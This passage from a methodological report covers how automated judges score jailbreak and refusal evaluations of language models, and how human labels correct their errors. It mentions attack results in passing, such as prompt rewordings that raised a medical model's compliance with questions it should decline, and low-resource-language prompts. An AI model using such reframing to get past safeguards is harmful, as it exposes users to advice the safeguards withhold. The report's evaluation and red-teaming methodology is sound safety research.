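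*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studied how much safety filters contribute to refusals and had four judges score the same stored responses from 40 experimental conditions. All four found a statistically significant difference in the same direction. The levels varied because the judges disagreed about responses that supply the structure of a harmful answer without its harmful details. *MJ* (2026) compared three safety classifiers and found that the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same while the rates changed somewhat. One model was much more resistant than several highly vulnerable ones, a gap large enough for any reasonable judge to detect easily.

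A judge can rank models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A complies with 20% of requests and model B with 25%. With the error rates above, the judge reports 22.0% and 26.3%, which is the right order. But suppose B tends to put a warning before its harmful answers, and the judge misses 40% of them instead of 10%. The judge then reports 18.8% for B, so B looks safer than A.

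The errors can be far larger than in this example. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared eight attack methods on three open-weight models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. For prompts in languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge and 2.7% under a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The main reason is probably that a list of English phrases cannot detect a refusal in another language. Any ranking that compared these prompts with English ones would depend almost entirely on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the order of two methods by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

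### Three judges that rarely agree

Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, claims that an ordering can hold even when judges agree very little. The July 2026 study tested a small medical model on 250 questions it was supposed to decline, each phrased six ways. The model answered each phrasing three times, for a total of 4,500 responses.

Three judges labelled every response as refusing, hedging or complying. The main one was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The second was a set of text patterns that, unlike most keyword judges, matched signs of compliance, such as a dose with units, as well as signs of refusal. The third was an entailment model, which tests whether one text implies another. It tested whether the response implied that the assistant had given the prohibited advice.

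All three judges chose the same label for only 36.1% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.26. The table shows compliance rates under each judge. Phrasing A is the unchanged question.

| Phrasing | gpt-oss-20b | Text patterns | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| B | 32.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| C | 32.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| D | 37.3% | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| E | 43.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
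| F | 53.1% | 33.3% | 9.9% |
| All | 38.0% | 17.9% | 6.5% |

The overall rate ranges from 6.5% to 38.0% depending on the judge, so it is hard to interpret unless the judge is named. Part of the gap comes from how often each judge uses the middle label, hedging. The entailment model applied it to 40% to 50% of responses, while gpt-oss-20b applied it to fewer than 5%.

The ordering of the phrasings is only partly preserved across judges, although Buskila concludes that it is preserved. Phrasing F ranks first or second under every judge, but phrasing E ranks second under gpt-oss-20b, last under the text patterns and first under the entailment model. The rank correlation with gpt-oss-20b, which would be 1 for identical orderings, is 0.37 for the text patterns and 0.43 for the entailment model. The correlation between the text patterns and the entailment model is −0.43.

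Phrasing E accounts for most of the disagreement between gpt-oss-20b and the text patterns. Without it, their rank correlation rises to 0.9. E states a piece of medical advice and asks whether the model agrees. It has the lowest rate of any phrasing under the patterns, even though Buskila warns that they might mistake a quotation of the advice for compliance, which would raise the rate. Perhaps the model often endorsed the advice without repeating it, leaving nothing for the patterns to match. Whatever the cause, the patterns' errors must differ from gpt-oss-20b's on E in a way they don't on the other phrasings.

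The differences from phrasing A also vary with the judge. All five rewordings raise the compliance rate under gpt-oss-20b, but B, C and D lower it under the entailment model. Only F raises it under all three judges, by 24, 20 and 4 points. Buskila also claims that the ordering of medical topics doesn't depend on the judge, but gives rates by topic only for gpt-oss-20b. There are no human labels to show which judge is most accurate.

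### Twenty panels from six models

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the membership of a panel of judges matters. It formed all 20 possible panels of three from six open-weight models, each from a different family and with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each panel decided by majority vote whether responses were harmful. The responses came from five models given the same 5,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. A judge's malformed output counted as a vote for "safe".

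The reference labels came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, rather than from people. Of Qwen3-14B's responses that were labelled harmless, the median panel wrongly flagged 10.8%, and the middle half of the panels ranged from 5.4% to 18.6%. Only about 6% of this model's responses were labelled harmful, so for a panel at the top of that range, false positives would outnumber harmful responses by about three to one.

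Chen and colleagues also tested a panel of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama Guard 3 on its own. They don't publish the share of responses each method flagged, but their other figures imply it. The last column is approximate because it combines medians for separate measures.

| Model tested | Reference: harmful | Three Llama copies | Llama Guard 3 | Typical mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
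| GLM-4-9B | 8% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% | 7% | 1% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| GLM-4-32B | 4% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 3% |

The four columns rank the models differently. GLM-4-9B has the highest harmful rate under the reference, but a typical mixed panel gives both Qwen models about twice GLM-4-9B's rate. Llama Guard gives Qwen3.5-9B the lowest rate of the five and phi-4 the second highest, although phi-4 is by far the safest under the reference. The formula for differences doesn't hold here because the error rates vary so much with the model tested. Llama Guard's false positive rate, for example, was 0.6% on Qwen3.5-9B and 7.4% on phi-4.

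The reference might be wrong about some of these responses. It is a Qwen model, as are two of the tested models, so it may be lenient towards text like its own. Chen and colleagues had a second large model check 100 of its labels and report 99 matches with a kappa of 0.795. Their published counts give a kappa of 0.94, and include only nine responses that either model labelled harmful. But the mixed panels and Llama Guard conflict whether or not the reference is right, since they rank the same responses differently.

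Mixing model families didn't reliably improve the labels. The median mixed panel had higher precision than the three Llama copies on both GLM models and lower on the other three. Still, responses with two votes for "harmful" were, on average, much more often harmful under the reference than those with one, and those with three votes more often still. Chen and colleagues suggest using the vote count to decide which responses need closer review. Publishing the count would also let readers apply a different voting rule.

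### Adding judges with a different standard

A judge that defines harm differently can change how a panel behaves on one subject but not on another. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general models judge responses to 56 requests about violence and other obvious harms. In English, the judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.90 on whether the model refused and 0.60 on whether the response was safe. On 300 requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, their agreement on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

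Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out on the second group by labelling most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. This is a consistent standard rather than random error, but the other judges in a panel of six would usually outvote it. With three more judges that shared its view, the verdict for the whole subject might reverse.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that using several judges doesn't guarantee reliability, and they suggest considering how much the judges agree when choosing a panel. Choosing by agreement would remove judges that apply a different standard, but it would also favour judges that make the same errors. It is safer to decide first which standard the evaluation should apply and then choose judges that people have found to follow it.

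Kadadekar's *Technical Report 167*, self-published in June 2026, examines how adding judges changes a verdict about the judges themselves. It covers 24 versions of small Llama and Qwen models, compressed to different degrees. A version counts as "judge-sensitive" if the lowest kappa between any two judges on the panel is below 0.70. With Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 as the judges, 18 versions were judge-sensitive. Adding ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 raised the number to 24. (One passage lists all four judges in the smaller panel, but the rest of the report contradicts it.)

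Kadadekar calls this the report's main positive finding, but it is weaker than it looks. Under the smaller panel, the six additional versions had been classed as "insufficient data" rather than stable, so every version that panel could classify was already judge-sensitive. Kadadekar also emphasizes that no version moved in the other direction. None could have on the same labels, because adding judges to a panel can lower its lowest kappa but never raise it. The average fall of 0.15 therefore can't show on its own that the new judges detected something the others had missed.

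For all six versions, the lowest kappa in the larger panel was exactly 0.000. Kadadekar interprets this as chance-level agreement. It is more likely that one judge gave every response the same label, because that also produces a kappa of 0 and would explain six identical values. The label counts would show whether this happened.

The report's recommendation is still sound. Kadadekar argues that such a classification depends on both the model and the panel, and that researchers should name the panel and show what happens when they remove one judge. The same applies to a compliance rate.

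### Wording for a bounded claim

A claim about refusals should include enough detail for readers to see how far it depends on the judges. Evaluators need to name each judge with its exact version and settings, publish the grading prompt, and state the voting rule, including how it handles ties. They should choose the panel and the rule before they see any labels. Six candidate judges and three voting rules already give 60 combinations of a three-judge panel and a rule, and an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the labels can often find one that gives a favourable verdict.

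Missing verdicts widen the range, but a second judge can limit the damage. Suppose the evaluation from the beginning of this section had 40 further responses that judge B did not label, and judge A labelled 10 of them "complied" and 30 "refused". If both judges must return "complied", only the 10 could still become successes, so the rate is between 200/1,040 and 210/1,040, or 19.2% to 20.2%. If one judge is enough, the 10 already count and only the 30 are open. The rate is then between 310/1,040 and 340/1,040, or 29.8% to 32.7%. A claim based on these figures could read as follows:

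> Model M (version, date) received 1,040 harmful requests from set R (version) and answered each once. Judge A (model, version, settings) and judge B (model, version, settings) labelled the responses using the prompt in the appendix, which counts partial help as compliance. Under the rule chosen in advance, a response counted as compliant if either judge labelled it "complied". Judge B returned no verdict for 40 responses. The compliance rate is 29.8% to 32.7%, depending on the missing verdicts, and exceeds the 25% limit. If the rule had required both judges to label a response "complied", the rate would be 19.2% to 20.2%, below the limit. Neither range accounts for errors that both judges share or chance variation in the choice of requests.

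With these labels, the model would meet a 35% limit and exceed a 15% limit under either rule, and the evaluators could report both results without qualification.

Evaluators comparing two models should report both models' rates under each judge and state how many judges agree on the direction of the difference. In the MedGemma study, the results support the claim that phrasing F raised the compliance rate by 4 to 24 points under all three judges. A claim about phrasing E should name the judge, because the rate rose under two judges and fell under the third.

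## Checking and correcting judges with human labels

When people label a sample of responses, evaluators can estimate each judge's false positive and false negative rates, which they can't get from a second judge. They can then use these rates to correct the compliance rate for the unlabeled responses.

### Choosing the sample

People should label responses without seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway them. They also shouldn't know which model or experimental condition produced a response. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a study of a model that accepts speech, hid the condition from its annotator.

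The human-labelled sample needs to include responses the judge labelled "refused" as well as ones it labelled "complied", because compliance that the judge missed appears only among those labelled "refused". With two judges, it makes sense for people to read many of the responses on which the judges disagree, but they must also read some on which the judges agree, to find shared errors. Each human label is then weighted by the number of responses it represents.

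In the earlier example, two judges agreed on 900 of 1,000 responses. Suppose people read all 100 disagreements and a random sample of the rest.

| Judges' labels | Responses | People read | Compliant | Weight | Estimated compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "complied" | 200 | 50 | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| Only A "complied" | 50 | 50 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Only B "complied" | 50 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Both "refused" | 700 | 100 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
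| All | 1,000 | 250 | 108 | | 261 |

The estimated compliance rate is 26.1%. Both judges missed about 21 compliant responses. The estimate of 21 is based on only three responses and has a 95% interval of about 4 to 60, so this group contributes most of the uncertainty in the compliance rate.

With the weights, judge A has a false positive rate of 4.7% (35 of 739 refusals) and a false negative rate of 17.6% (46 of 261 compliant responses). Without them, the same 250 labels would give 14.1% and 25.9%, because disagreements make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of all responses.

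### The correction formula

Evaluators can use the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate to work back to the true rate. With r for the reported rate, t for the true compliance rate, f for the judge's false positive rate and m for its false negative rate, the formula is

r = f + (1 − f − m)t.

Solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (1 − f − m).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. For judge A, which reported 25%, the correction gives (0.25 − 0.047) / (1 − 0.047 − 0.176) = 26.1%, the same as the weighted count. With the unweighted error rates, it would give 18%.

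The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. The formula can also give impossible values. If judge A reported a rate of 3% for another model, the corrected rate would be negative, and evaluators could conclude only that the true rate is probably close to zero.

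### A worked example with 270 responses

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with harmful requests in English and Hausa. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 933 of 1,440 responses (64.8%) "unsafe", which corresponds to "complied" in this report. To check the judge, two experts labelled a random sample of 270 responses.

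The paper gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 responses (10 false positives and 26 false negatives). The conventional false positive rate divides by the number of refusals, and the conventional false negative rate divides by the number of compliant responses. We can work out both counts from the judge's precision of 94.4%, which implies about 167 correct "unsafe" labels.

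| | Judge: "unsafe" | Judge: "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: "unsafe" | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| People: "safe" | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Total | 177 | 93 | 270 |

The false positive rate is therefore 10/77 = 13.0%, and the false negative rate is 26/193 = 13.5%. In this sample the judge reported a rate of 65.6%, which corrects to

(0.6556 − 0.1299) / (1 − 0.1299 − 0.1347) = 71.5%.

The corrected rate has to equal the 193/270 that people found, because the error rates come from the same responses. The formula becomes useful on the full study, where it raises the judge's rate from 64.8% to 70.4%.

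Using the published rates of 3.7% and 9.6% in the formula would give almost the same answer, 70.5%, but only because the two conventional rates happen to be nearly equal. For future-tense requests, the judge's figure was 42.8%, which the conventional rates lower to 40.5% and the published rates raise to 45.1%.

Not all of the attack success rates Said and Sani report are conservative lower bounds. They describe the rates that way because the judge missed more compliance than it wrongly flagged. But when few responses comply, the judge can mislabel more refusals as compliance than it misses compliant responses. With these error rates, it overstates any true rate below about 49%, including the one for the future tense.

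### How many labels?

The corrected rate is uncertain because the error rates come from a sample. Leaving out some small adjustments, Lee and colleagues' formula for its variance is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/R + t² m(1 − m)/C] / (1 − f − m)²,

where n is the number of responses the judge labelled, and R and C are the numbers of refusals and compliant responses in the human sample. If we treat Said and Sani's 270 responses as a simple random sample, the 95% interval around 70.4% extends about 6.5 points in each direction. With 100 human labels in the same proportions it would extend 9.7 points, and with 50 labels 13 points. Running the judge on more responses would help little. Even an unlimited number would leave 5.5 points of uncertainty with 270 human labels.

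Evaluators can also use the formula to decide which responses humans should label. If the judge's two error rates are about equal and it labels 10% of responses "complied", Lee and colleagues recommend a sample with about nine refusals for every compliant response. False positives matter most here because nearly all responses are refusals. Evaluators don't know the error rates in advance, but they can first estimate them from a pilot of about ten responses of each kind.

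An evaluator could also ignore the judge and count the human labels. In Said and Sani's sample this gives 71.5%, give or take 5.4 points, a narrower interval than the corrected judge provides. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on both kinds of response is worth using only if it labels more than about 85% of each correctly when the compliance rate is near 50%. The required accuracy is higher at other rates, reaching about 93% for a rate of 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, was good enough.

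### Using the human labels twice

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses human labels only to estimate the judge's errors. If the labeled responses are a random sample of the evaluation, the labels also give a direct estimate of the compliance rate. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels in both ways. It starts with the compliance rate people found in the sample, then adds the judge's rate on the unlabeled responses minus its rate on the sample. PPI++, a refined version, scales this adjustment by how informative the judge is. For Said and Sani's data, we calculate a compliance rate of 71.0%, plus or minus 4.2 points.

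| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 64.8% | ±2.5, ignoring judge errors |
| Judge's rate × precision | 61.1% | not calculated |
| Human labels alone | 71.5% | ±5.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70.4% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | 71.0% | ±4.2 |

The second row uses the correction from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the compliance that the judge missed. In Said and Sani's data, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction. People found that 26 of the judge's 93 "safe" labels (28%) were wrong. The judge labelled 35.2% of all responses "safe", so it missed about 9.8 points of compliance, and adding these to 61.1% gives roughly 71%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* couldn't add missed compliance because people had read only responses that a judge flagged.

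Scaling by precision still addresses a real problem. False positives accumulate when an evaluation counts an attack as successful if any of several responses is flagged. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge mislabels a fraction f of refusals and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. At f = 2%, the judge would wrongly report success on 64% of requests after 50 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied on many attempts fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after the correction. Evaluators who use the Rogan-Gladen formula for such a test need error rates for whole sets of attempts, not for single responses.

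### Do error rates carry over?

Reusing a judge's error rates for a new model would save a lot of labelling. The Rogan-Gladen formula allows this even if the new model complies at a different rate, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference normally needs new human labels for each model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when error rates differ. The judges decided whether two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. The questions weren't about safety, but they had known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

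| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The uncorrected estimate already favoured the wrong model, and correcting it with error rates shared between the models made it far worse. Using separate rates avoided this but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right leader but exaggerated its lead. In mathematics, the shared correction produced a clear but false lead for Qwen, even though the two values of J didn't differ significantly.

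Safety judges' error rates also vary by field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three automated judges against 600 human labels. The panel had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall, but it missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a model complied with 40% of requests in both fields, and the false positive rate were 2.3% in each, the panel would report 28% for biology and 37% for cybersecurity. Correcting both with the overall error rates would give 35% and 47%, widening the gap from 9 to 12 points even though the true rates are equal.

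In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges' accuracy also changed with the model and the attack, so evaluators should label some responses from every model and condition they want to compare. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* used 120 human labels from one condition to correct that condition's success rate from 76.7% to about 87% (approximate range 83% to 95%), but did not correct the rates in its other conditions. Even in the labelled condition, it estimated the judge's false positive rate from only 21 refusals, two of which the judge had mislabelled.

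Fiedler asks researchers to report the judge's error rates with intervals, the number of human labels, and whether the compared models use the same correction. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

### When people are wrong or disagree

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 requests and a judge labels every response correctly, but the only human reader mislabels 5% of the compliant responses and 5% of the refusals. The reader then labels 140 responses "complied", of which 95 are compliant and 45 are refusals. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge appears to miss 32% of compliant responses, and the correction raises the estimated compliance rate from the true 10% to 14%. With a majority vote among three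 such readers, the corrected estimate would be 10.6% if they made their mistakes independently.

Experts do disagree with each other. Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 between their two experts. But the table of judge and human labels above also gives a kappa of 0.692, so the paper may have reported the judge's agreement with the human labels as the experts' agreement with each other. If so, we don't know how closely the experts agreed.

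The rubric also determines what counts as an error. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), for example, counts responses that people called "partially successful" as successes. The correction can therefore only estimate the rate that people would find with their own rubric.

Human labels also depend on what the labellers know. The *AI Security Leaderboard* team members who labelled its 600 responses specialise in testing safeguards, not in biology or chemistry. They may have accepted some biology answers that a biologist would find useless. If so, part of the panel's 33% miss rate on biology is due to labelling errors.

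### The alternative annotator test

Since people also make mistakes, evaluators may want to know whether a judge is at least as good as another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 responses:

1. Leave out one annotator and compare that person's labels, and the judge's, with the labels of the remaining annotators.
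2. Count the share of responses on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the absent annotator does, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of a judge. The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
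4. Repeat this for every annotator, with an adjustment for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Said and Sani's two experts would be too few for the test. The basic version is also risky when compliance is rare. Suppose three experts agree that 5 of 100 responses comply, and a judge labels everything "refused". The judge ties with each expert on 95 responses and loses on 5, so its share is 0.95 and the expert's is 1. The difference of 0.05 is well within the margin of 0.2, so the judge passes without finding any of the compliant responses. Calderon and colleagues' variant for imbalanced labels is the better choice for refusals.

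*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every response. It repeatedly draws three human labels per response, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the judge passes if the test rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. The judge that always returns "refused" would fail in the example above, because the experts agree perfectly and any added disagreement would exceed that limit.

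With the default prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings, agreement among the human annotators (alpha) was only 0.20, and replacing one annotator with a model lowered it for 10 of 11 models. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that chose labels at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

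A pass also applies only to the kind of text tested. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied Calderon and colleagues' test to judges that grade answers to German law problems, with three blind human reviews per answer. Two judges passed on answers written by people. Refusal judges read text written by models, so they need to pass on that kind of text. Even if they do, their errors will still need to be corrected for.
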